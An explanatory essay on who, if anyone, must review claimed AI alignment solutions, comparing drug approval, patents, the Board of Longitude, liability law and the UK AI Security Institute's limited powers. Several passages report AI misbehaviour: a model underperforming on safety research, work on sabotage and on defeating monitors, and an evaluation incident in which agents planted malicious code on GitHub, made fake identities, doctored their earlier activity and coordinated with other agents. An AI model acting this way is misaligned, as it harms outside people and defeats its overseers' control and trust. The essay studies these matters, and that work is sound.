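# Who is responsible for reviewing claimed AI alignment solutions, and who has the authority to do so

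## Who is responsible for reviewing an alignment solution?

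## What does it mean to be responsible for reviewing an alignment solution?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching or testing it. Alignment is also the research field that tries to build such systems. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers inside and outside those companies propose methods, proofs and designs that they say will make these models aligned. Somebody has to check whether those claims are true, but it is not obvious who. The body responsible for checking may be unable to tell whether a claim is true, and people who can tell may have no way to change what a company builds or releases.

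Alignment is hard to confirm because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the outputs score well with human or automated graders. A model that tells the truth can earn nearly the same score as one that tells graders what they like to hear, because the two behave differently only where the graders never looked or could not judge. A standard worry is that a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to keep people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because it cannot finish any task once it stops running.

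Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. In 2019, prominent computer scientists were debating whether an AI system could ever learn human values. Language models have eased that worry, since they learn a good deal about human values from their training text. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told the same outlet that the field is still working "on easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. He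 wrote in *AI #197*, from December 2026, that there is no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person.

Some of this disagreement is about what would count as a solution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens a series of essays on solving alignment by saying that he means the version of the problem that concerns full-blown superintelligence. Someone who has made today's chatbots more honest has not addressed that version, but may still fairly claim to have solved something. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike distinguishes alignment research that stays perpetually ahead of AI capabilities from a solution that works once and for all. A once-and-for-all solution would require one enormous verdict from reviewers, while research that has to stay ahead would require a new verdict with every generation of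 models.

### Three kinds of claim

Some claims come from people who do not work for a frontier developer. They typically offer a document, perhaps with an experiment on a small public model. A reviewer can read all of it, if the proposer is willing to share it, but has to guess whether the result would carry over to a model thousands of times larger. Proposer and critic may also never agree on whether the idea has failed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and his co-authors proposed an AI system that stays uncertain about what people want, and so treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it ought to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem, thinks critics have refuted the proposal, but Russell apparently disagrees.

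A developer's statement that its own model or method is aligned enough is a different sort of claim. It usually appears around a release, in a system card, which describes a new model and the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic published one with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a release that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, counted among the week's three big stories. In such documents, developers claim that a particular model, with particular safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use, and seldom that they have solved alignment. This fits what Leike told Transformer, that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. The claim is more modest than those most outsiders make, but in some ways harder to check, because the company holds the model, the training records and the unpublished test results. The company also decides what counts as "enough", and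 it earns money if it decides that the model qualifies.

AI systems now produce alignment methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and gave each one a known fault to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each one searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, reads the benchmark scores and tries again. A method is scored by how much of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result it closes, so going from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap.

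The best of these methods significantly reduced the ten faults tested. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. The team gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods outperformed theirs. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help.

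Those results cover faults that somebody already knows how to measure, as Chen and colleagues stress. They regard this work as comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a fix works. Where no good benchmark exists, a person has to judge the method and can miss the AI system's mistakes. The work also came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used Anthropic's model, so this claim also has close ties to a developer. A reviewer may have to examine the AI system that wrote the method as well as the method itself. Mowshowitz reported in the same November issue that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If that holds up, a weak method from such a system might have a cause other than the difficulty of the problem.

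### A question on LessWrong

*Who determines whether an alignment proposal is the definitive alignment solution?* (MiguelDev, 2023) raised the problem from an outsider's perspective on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the public discussion of alignment takes place. MiguelDev posted it on 3 October 2023, a month before the UK government announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

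He asked what process exists for validating a highly probable alignment solution, who is responsible for reviewing one, and whether LessWrong was the place for it or researchers had a specialised network. He could see only one route, which was for the researcher to demonstrate the method in a real-world setting and get it through peer review. He disliked this because publishing the technique would also make it available to people who only want to make AI systems more capable.

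Later in the thread he explained that he had a particular case in mind, a prototype of a shutdown mechanism. He said that one step of it was potentially hazardous and that he wanted a reliable and skilled team to assess it. The prototype very probably applied a method he had been describing on the forum for months. *Archetypal Transfer Learning*, a LessWrong reference page he last edited in July 2023, describes further training a language model on artificial stories so that it picks up a pattern of conduct from them. The page gives a shutdown rate of 57.33% for GPT-2 XL, a small OpenAI model. Nine days after asking his question, he reported a rate of 97.33% and offered the details only to people who filled in a form and did an interview.

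A reviewer would have had many questions. The "shutdown" was only a phrase, "activate oath", which the training stories taught the model to write when an AI system in the story judged that its own intelligence could harm people. Writing that phrase is quite different from letting an operator stop a running system. The method also worked much less well on GPT-Neo, a model with over a billion more parameters. He suggested this was because GPT-Neo's training data held less discussion of the dangers of AI, but acknowledged that this explanation was speculative. These problems don't prove the idea worthless, but they suggest that a competent reader could have given him useful comments in an afternoon, if anyone had had the job of reading his work.

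The fullest answer came from a commenter who said they did not work professionally in AI safety. They wrote that nobody is legally responsible for reviewing alignment solutions in the way that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is for drugs, which it must approve before companies may sell them. The commenter hoped that the UK's AI task force, which grew into the UK AISI, would soon have the competence and mandate to do the job, and that other countries or an international body would follow. The commenter was also sure that the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would feel a "personal responsibility to humanity" to examine a real plan closely if it got their attention and passed a first look.

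The commenter thought LessWrong was probably the best place at the time to discuss ideas for evaluating alignment, but said that a forum cannot stop anyone from launching anything and that its openness makes it a poor place for hazardous details. Apart from gossip, the commenter had never heard of a specialised network, and asked MiguelDev not to run anything dangerous before a review. MiguelDev replied that he did not live in the UK and that the field needed a dedicated organisation for this. The forum's index lists the question with a score of minus one and six comments, including one from a user who wondered why people had voted down a sincere question.

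The answer is limited evidence about institutions, because an anonymous amateur wrote it more than three years ago and the part about safety teams is a guess about how strangers would behave. Its most useful part is where the commenter asks MiguelDev whether he wants a trusted arbiter, people competent to evaluate, or someone to blame if things go wrong. The commenter added that one body would ideally fill all of these roles, but that nothing guarantees this.

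### Four meanings of "responsible"

An arbiter in the commenter's sense needs both a duty to take up cases and the power to enforce verdicts, and it is possible to have one without the other. The comparison with the FDA is about the duty, and the complaint about the forum is about its lack of enforcement power. Separating the two gives four meanings in all.

A duty to review is a legal obligation to examine a submitted claim and decide on it. An office that must accept a file but may leave it unexamined has no such duty. Suppose a parliament ordered its patent office to rule within ninety days on every alignment method filed with it, and shielded the office from any consequences of its rulings. The office would have a duty to review, but no staff who had ever trained a large model and no power to make developers follow its decisions.

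Competence is the ability to reach a verdict that deserves belief. It depends as much on access as on expertise. Even a highly skilled researcher is not competent to judge a claim about how a developer trained a chatbot if they can only type questions into the public version. A university group that studies deception in AI systems might find the flaw in a published method within a week, but it has no obligation to look, no company has to listen to it, and no one can hold it liable for missing something.

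Authority is the ability to put a verdict into effect. It can be a legal right to demand information, run an assessment, or restrict or stop a model. It can also be practical, coming from access, reputation, a contract or a position inside the company. For example, a firm that rents computing power to a developer could halt a training run by cutting off the supply, if its contract allowed. It would have that authority even if it employed no alignment researchers and had no duty to conduct a review or explain a mistaken decision.

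Being answerable means bearing consequences for a wrong verdict, whether in court, before a legislature or by losing a job. A reviewer can be wrong by passing a method that later fails or by rejecting one that would have worked. Wrongful rejections are much harder to notice because nobody sees what the rejected method would have done, so a reviewer who fears only visible failures has a reason to reject methods. An insurer that has already agreed to cover a developer's losses is answerable in a crude way. It pays if the model does harm, even though it never examined the alignment claim, could not have judged it, and has no right under the policy to stop the release.

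The most important gap depends on who is making the claim. For an outsider like MiguelDev, the first problem is that nobody has a duty to read his file. Many people will read a developer's statement about its own model, but the harder problem is that the people with the best access work for the company making the claim. When an AI system proposes a method, the main problem may well be whether reviewers are competent to judge it, especially on problems that no benchmark can settle.

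Besides the UK AISI, the candidates include the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US Department of Commerce. Developers have their own safety teams, and some also let outside organisations test their models or check their safety claims. The four meanings of "responsible" should be considered separately for each body.

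| Body | Duty to review | Competence | Authority | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| European Commission's AI Office | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CAISI and other US authorities | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Developers' safety teams | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Outside evaluators | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Research forums and journals | ? | ? | ? | ? |

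## Does any law oblige anyone to examine a proposed solution?

The commenter who answered MiguelDev in 2023 wrote that nobody has a legal duty to review alignment solutions the way the FDA reviews drugs. That was still true in early December 2026. Even a duty like the FDA's would help outsiders less than they might expect. The FDA has to rule on products that somebody wants to sell, but it doesn't have to look into every idea for a cure, and many alignment proposals are closer to such ideas than to finished products.

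### Drug approval

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. Any person may apply for approval. The application must include full reports of studies into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling.

Most of the work comes earlier, because the applicant normally needs results from tests on people. A trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives its design and the results of earlier tests, and the FDA can stop it at any time if it poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The applicant can ask for a meeting to agree on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change that agreement only if the applicant consents or the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue.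 The applicant therefore knows in advance what evidence will count, and the FDA can't easily raise its requirements after seeing the results.

The applicant carries the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. Two weeks of testing without harm would not be enough for a pill that patients are supposed to take for years. The FDA must also refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it does what the label claims. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies, run by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. One good trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

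The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two sides agree on a longer period. A rejected applicant has 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The judges don't test the drug again, and they must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Still, the appeal helps prevent wrongful rejections from going unnoticed, since a rejected company has money at stake and somewhere to complain. After approval, the FDA must withdraw it if later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, and the Secretary of Health can suspend it immediately if there is an imminent hazard to the public.

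If Congress copied this system for AI, developers would need approval to release their models. The FDA examines a manufacturing method only as part of an application for the drug it produces, and an AI regulator would probably examine an alignment method only as part of a developer's application for a model. MiguelDev could not have submitted his shutdown method by itself. He would have needed a model to sell and the money to run trials on it, or a developer willing to use his method. An FDA for AI would therefore make review of developers' claims compulsory, but would change little for most outsiders.

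### Patent examination

Patent law comes closer to giving outsiders the review they want. *Statutory Authority for Examination*, a page from the US Patent and Trademark Office, reproduces the rule that the office's director "shall cause an examination to be made" of an application and must issue the patent if the applicant qualifies. Someone with an alignment method could write it up, pay the fee, and have an official with technical training read it. The U.S. Code's *Examination of application* chapter also provides for notice of a rejection and an appeal to a specialised board.

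The examiner asks whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to others in the field, whether the applicant has described it properly and whether it is useful. The usefulness requirement is only a weak check on whether the invention works. According to the USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, the applicant needs just one specific and substantial use that a person of ordinary skill in the field would find credible. Examiners must accept the applicant's factual statements about that use unless they have evidence that would give such a person a legitimate reason to doubt them. The claimed use only has to be more likely than not to be real.

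Safety is not part of this test. Even for a drug, examiners may not ask for evidence that it is safe in people or how effective it is, because Congress made other agencies responsible for regulating drugs. An inventor can therefore hold a valid patent on a drug that the FDA would never approve for sale.

Some alignment proposals would still fail. In a case discussed in the USPTO guidelines, a court refused a patent on short DNA sequences because their only use was in learning more about the genes they came from. A theoretical idea that might lead to an alignment method after more research could fail for the same reason. Under the guidelines, a claim to cure an incurable disease may also need much more evidence than a claim to relieve a symptom. By analogy, an examiner might accept a claim to reduce flattery in small chatbots based on a modest experiment, but ask for much more evidence for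 a claim to align superintelligence.

A patent would also be an odd reward for solving alignment. It lets the owner stop others from using the invention for a number of years but doesn't require anyone to adopt it. An owner who refused to license a good safety method could keep it out of every other company's models. The patent office publishes most applications after 18 months, which would not have suited MiguelDev, who was wary of publishing his technique.

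### The Board of Longitude

In 1714, the British Parliament set up a public body to judge solutions to a single technical problem, finding longitude at sea. Sailors could work out their latitude from the sun and stars, but had no reliable way to tell how far east or west they were. The Longitude Act promised £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator, and smaller prizes for less accurate methods. The commissioners who would judge the entries, later known as the Board of Longitude, included the Astronomer Royal, the president of the Royal Society, senior naval officials and mathematics professors from Oxford and Cambridge. They could pay for experiments on promising ideas. To win the full £20,000, a method had to stay accurate to half a degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, and it had to be practicable and useful at sea.

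The Longitude Act of 1714 is the closest historical match to what MiguelDev was asking for, but it did not quite impose a duty to review. Parliament gave the commissioners power to receive proposals but set no deadline for considering them, and they held their first recorded meeting in 1737, 23 years later. Before then, proposers published pamphlets or wrote to individual commissioners, who chose whether to answer.

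Many of the proposals were weak. William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, whose campaigning helped to bring about the prize, wanted to station ships at known positions across the ocean and have them fire shells into the sky at fixed times. Sailors would have judged their distance from a ship by the time between the flash and the bang, but nobody could anchor ships in water that deep. Later correspondents sent in perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, for which Parliament had offered no prize. The commissioners could reject such ideas after reading them, without paying for a voyage. A body that had to test alignment methods on large models would also need to screen proposals by reading them first, because testing every one would be too expensive.

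The Board's long dispute was over a strong proposal, which was to find longitude with an accurate clock. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sailor who knows the time at home can work out longitude by comparing it with local time. To win the full prize, a clock had to be less than two minutes out at the end of the voyage, which corresponds to half a degree of longitude. John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent decades building such clocks, and the Board funded him for much of that time.

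Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, went to Jamaica in 1761–62 and by his reckoning was only about five seconds out. The commissioners replied that the result might be luck and that they did not know Jamaica's longitude well enough to check it. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the error was about 39 seconds, or less than ten nautical miles. The Board now agreed that the watch had kept within the limit, but said that one excellent watch was not yet a method the navy could use. It required Harrison to explain how the watch worked and show that other people could make it.

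Parliament wrote these conditions into a new Act in 1765. Harrison received half the prize after disclosing his design, but thought he had met the original rules and the commissioners had then changed them. He also distrusted Nevil Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal, and therefore a commissioner, that year. Maskelyne favoured a rival method based on the position of the moon, and reported unfavourably on the watch after testing it at Greenwich. Harrison eventually took his complaint to King George III, and Parliament paid him another £8,750 in 1773. The Board never awarded him the rest of the prize.

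Both sides had a point. The Act required a method that was practicable at sea, and a navy with hundreds of ships could not rely on one watch by one elderly craftsman. But the commissioners should have settled what "practicable" meant before the first voyage, much as the FDA can now agree on a trial design in advance. A similar dispute could arise in alignment. An inventor could show that a method works on one model while adjusting the training by hand, and reviewers could reasonably ask whether other teams would get the same result on other models. If nobody had written that condition down beforehand, the inventor would feel cheated, as Harrison did.

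### What alignment lacks

| | Drug approval | Patent examination | Board of Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | An application to sell a drug | An application for a patent | A proposal to the commissioners |
| Standard | Evidence that the drug is safe and works as labelled | New, not obvious, well described, credibly useful | Within half a degree for the full prize, and practicable at sea |
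| Deadline | 180 days, unless both sides agree to extend it | No fixed date for a decision | None |
| Effect of the decision | Permits or bars sale | Grants or denies a right to exclude others | Pays or withholds money |
| Appeal | Federal court of appeals | Specialised board, then the courts | None in the Act; Harrison went to the king |

No government in the world requires an official to read a proposed alignment method, apply a legal standard to it or reply by a certain date. If an official did reply, the reply would neither permit nor prevent the release of a model. The EU's AI Act and some newer American laws put duties on developers, but they don't create a procedure for submitting an alignment method and getting a ruling on it.

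The missing standard is probably the hardest gap to fill. A legislature could easily create an application form and set a deadline, but it would also have to tell reviewers what to look for. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four popular proposals for regulating AI in the United States, including licensing and auditing. They argue that all four run into trouble because experts don't agree on the technical standards that would turn a goal such as "trustworthy" into something an official can check. They also expect it to be hard to write licensing standards that hold across all of a system's uses.

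If the evidence will always be thin, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Under the drug rule, a regulator that could not tell whether a model was aligned would have to refuse it, and a strict regulator might refuse every frontier model. Under something like the patent rule, the regulator would accept the developer's account unless it had evidence to the contrary, and might approve nearly all frontier models. A pessimist like Mowshowitz would presumably want the drug rule for a superintelligence. A developer that expects to improve its safeguards step by step would find that rule much harder to accept.

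Guha and colleagues take the lack of agreed standards as a reason not to rush into heavy regulation. But the history of drug approval suggests that a duty to review can help produce the standards it needs, at least when the basic method of testing already exists. Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, but did not require proof that they worked until 1962. The 1962 requirement called for well-controlled studies, which gave companies a strong reason to run many more of them. Medicine already had the controlled trial by then, and whether alignment has a comparable method is a separate question.

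### Writing to the government

Americans have a constitutional right to petition their government, but not a right to a reply. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this in *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees, Local 1315* (1979). A state highway commission would consider a worker's complaint only if the worker submitted it directly, and ignored complaints from the union. Lower courts thought this violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed them, holding that the amendment protects people who speak and petition from retaliation, but does not oblige the government "to listen, to respond" or to bargain with a union.

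Expertise does not give anyone a constitutional right to be heard by U.S. officials. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), twenty college instructors objected to a law under which their employer held formal policy discussions only with representatives chosen by a union they had not joined. A lower court had sided with them, partly because faculty members traditionally have a say in running colleges. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the instructors had no constitutional right to make officials listen to them, whether as citizens, state employees or academics. The majority's reasons were largely practical. Governments make so many decisions affecting so many people that they might be unable to function if the constitution dictated whom they had to hear, and judges would have no workable way to define or enforce such a right. Officials are likewise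 free to read or ignore an alignment researcher's proof, however brilliant it is.

The court left room for legislatures to be more generous, and Congress has been, in one narrow area. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, anyone with an interest in the matter can petition a federal agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency must respond within a reasonable time, and if it refuses, it must give prompt notice and a brief statement of its grounds, according to *Petitions for Rulemaking*, a bulletin from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* describes the mechanism as potentially efficient and arguably underused.

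An outsider could try to use this by petitioning an agency to require developers to install a shutdown method. The agency would have to answer the petition, but it might reply that Congress never gave it power over AI models, which it could do without reading the technical part. A petition that only asked the agency to evaluate the method would not qualify, because it doesn't ask for a rule.

Going to court would not help much. According to *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight*, a law review article on these cases, a judge asks only whether the agency abused its discretion in refusing the petition. A petitioner who wins gets the start of a rulemaking process, which the agency still controls. A "reasonable time" can also be very long. *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions*, a press release from the environmental advocacy group PEER, claims that one branch of the Environmental Protection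 Agency fully addressed less than 5% of the petitions it received over 30 years. PEER has an interest in making the agency look bad, and one branch may not be typical, but petitioners can't count on a quick reply.

The European Union formally offers more. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the treaty languages to an answer in the same language, but the answer does not have to include a technical assessment.

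### Negligence and product liability

General law puts more pressure on developers than on governments. A company that carelessly injures someone may have to pay for the harm, and courts have sometimes set a demanding standard for what a careful company should know and do.

The classic case on safety equipment is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts that would have led a prudent captain to seek harbour, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still held the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device, so its customs can't determine what reasonable care requires.

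In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against companies that made asbestos insulation. Clarence Borel had installed the insulation for more than thirty years and developed fatal lung disease. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries about its products, and test them as thoroughly as the danger warrants. The companies could not avoid liability by saying they did not know of the danger, because researchers had been publishing on asbestos disease for decades and the companies had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

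Together, the two cases give a developer a reason to follow alignment research. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and the user comes to harm. The user's family might point to the methods that Chen and colleagues published for reducing sycophancy, and ask why the developer used nothing similar. It would be a poor defence to say that competitors didn't either (*Hooper*) or that nobody at the company had read the paper (*Borel*). The developer would have a better defence if one of these methods had failed on its own models or made them worse in other ways, but it could only say so if it had tested the method.

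Whether this reasoning applies to AI models depends partly on whether a court treats a model as a product. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires its member states to treat software as a product in liability law. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

None of this gives someone who proposes a method a right to have it reviewed. A manufacturer owes its duty of care to the people its product might hurt, so the user's family could sue, but MiguelDev could not sue a developer for ignoring him. Nor would the developer have to reply to him or record why it rejected his idea. The duty also covers only what an expert should have known. The tugs in *Hooper* lacked a radio that anyone could buy and that plainly worked, whereas MiguelDev had only a small model that had learned to write a phrase. A company that had never heard of his method could easily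 persuade a judge that it had been reasonably careful.

Liability also applies only after the harm. That may be enough for a chatbot that misleads its users, because the company can expect many such cases and has a reason to prevent them. It works much less well against a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The damage could easily exceed everything the developer owns, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue.

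Liability may even discourage companies from reviewing obscure proposals. If a company's engineers read an unsolicited proposal and reject it, and the company's model later fails in the way the proposal predicted, a court could treat their emails as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Under *Borel*, a company has a poor excuse for not knowing what is in the leading journals, but a much better one for not knowing what is in a file a stranger emailed, so a cautious company lawyer might well advise the engineers not to open it.

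## What can the UK AI Security Institute review, and what can it compel?

The commenter who answered MiguelDev in 2023 hoped that the UK's AI task force would soon have the competence and the mandate to review alignment solutions. Its successor, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), now has much of that competence. In mid-2026, AISI reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But no Act of Parliament created AISI or gave it a mandate, so it has no statutory duty to examine anyone's alignment method and no legal power over any developer.

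### A research body without a statute

The UK government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in the summer of 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a government policy paper, said the institute would test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. For loss of control, one of the four areas it planned to test first, evaluators would look at whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

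The government also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Part of the reason seems to have been technical. The government accepted that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities and might not show that its safeguards work, which is a good reason not to certify models as safe. But this means that when a developer releases a model after an AISI test, only the developer has decided that the model is safe enough.

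Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. According to a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse images, and not on bias or free speech. Alignment remained in its remit. In a written statement, reproduced on the UK Parliament's page *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

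According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government. Ministers made all these changes by announcement. They could presumably close AISI the same way, whereas closing a regulator that Parliament had created would normally take another Act.

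Without a statute, AISI also cannot demand a model from a developer, set binding conditions or block a release. It can ask for a model, recommend safeguards and object to a release. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has statutory powers.

### What AISI does with its access

AISI tested 16 models in its first year. It ran automated sets of hundreds of questions, had specialists probe models for dangerous abilities, and ran experiments to measure how much models helped people, such as novices, with potentially harmful tasks. AISI warned that these tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe.

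Testing what a model can do is not enough to check its alignment, because a model that could deceive its operators may never do so. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a team within AISI that tests what models tend to do, including unreleased models from several frontier developers. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the team tries to build realistic scenarios and measure how often models notice they are being tested.

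In November 2025, AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it reported on its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier developers use on their own AI systems. This work is the closest AISI comes to reviewing a developer's claim that its model is aligned, but the developer chooses what to hand over, and AISI does not publish every result.

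Publishing its findings gives AISI some practical authority, because a developer can ignore private advice more easily than a report that customers, journalists and legislators can read. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The result had no legal effect on OpenAI, but it might well matter to a bank choosing a model to write its software.

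AISI has also tried to improve how developers argue that their systems are safe. In November 2024, it published a template for a simple safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the template, the developer argues that its model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyber-attacks. Once models become good at hacking, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards would stop an attack, or that the model is aligned and would not attempt one. Writing the argument down lets reviewers look for its weakest step. But AISI cannot require a developer to write a safety case, and has no duty to rule on one it receives.

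### The 122 runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent gets a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To see what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

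On 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They shut down every run within an hour. In the transcripts, they counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

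In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

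Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Their instructions didn't forbid it either, because AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. That mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not say how far the agents were treating the exercise as fiction, or how common such behaviour would be under other conditions. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that Anthropic's training reliably makes Mythos 5 act as its operators intend.

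The finding did not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Anthropic said it planned its own alignment assessment of the transcripts, but AISI could not have ordered one or required any change to the model.

AISI did most of the immediate work itself. It told GitHub about the incident, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and promised to limit internet access more tightly and monitor its tests live. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Eastern Eye, AISI suspended further testing of Mythos and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. AISI had a lot to explain, because it had left internet access open without monitoring closely enough. But it is odd that the evaluator had to explain itself in public while the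 company whose model made most of the attacks did not.

### The Alignment Project

A researcher with an alignment method but no frontier model can get something a little like a review from the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in July 2025. The fund covers alignment and control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned). According to AISI's *How to apply*, it was open to researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profits worldwide, and to independent teams. MiguelDev lived outside the UK, but that would not have ruled him out.

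Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible and original, whether the results would be useful in practice, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor's help, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications. AISI promised to tell applicants the outcome, which officials don't have to do for someone who simply writes in with an idea.

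AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI shortlisted 101 and had chosen 60 by February 2026, when the fund had grown to £27 million. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. If AISI kept to it, most applicants got a quick screening rather than a technical examination.

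AISI funds projects to answer open questions that seem worth answering, so a grant does not show that a method works. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new optimiser is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer the result of training. The Stanford team will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether its predictability gives any practical control over what a model learns. Anyone asked to certify the method would need these results first.

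A funder also looks for different things than a reviewer does. Originality and a strong track record help an applicant win a grant, but an unoriginal method from an unknown researcher might work well. Rejection doesn't show that a method fails, since some of the more than 700 unsuccessful applications may have had a sound idea and a poor budget. Someone who thinks their method is finished and only wants it reviewed would have to present it as a research project to test the method. AISI does check each project's final report to see whether the team has met the agreed outcomes, but a team could meet them by running good experiments that show its idea fails.

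The fund's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Each backer may score applications by its own criteria. This arrangement is reasonable for a research fund, since developers would have to use the results. It would be a serious problem for a certifying body, because companies would be paying for verdicts on methods they wanted to use. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it had to certify a method it had funded.

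### Losing access

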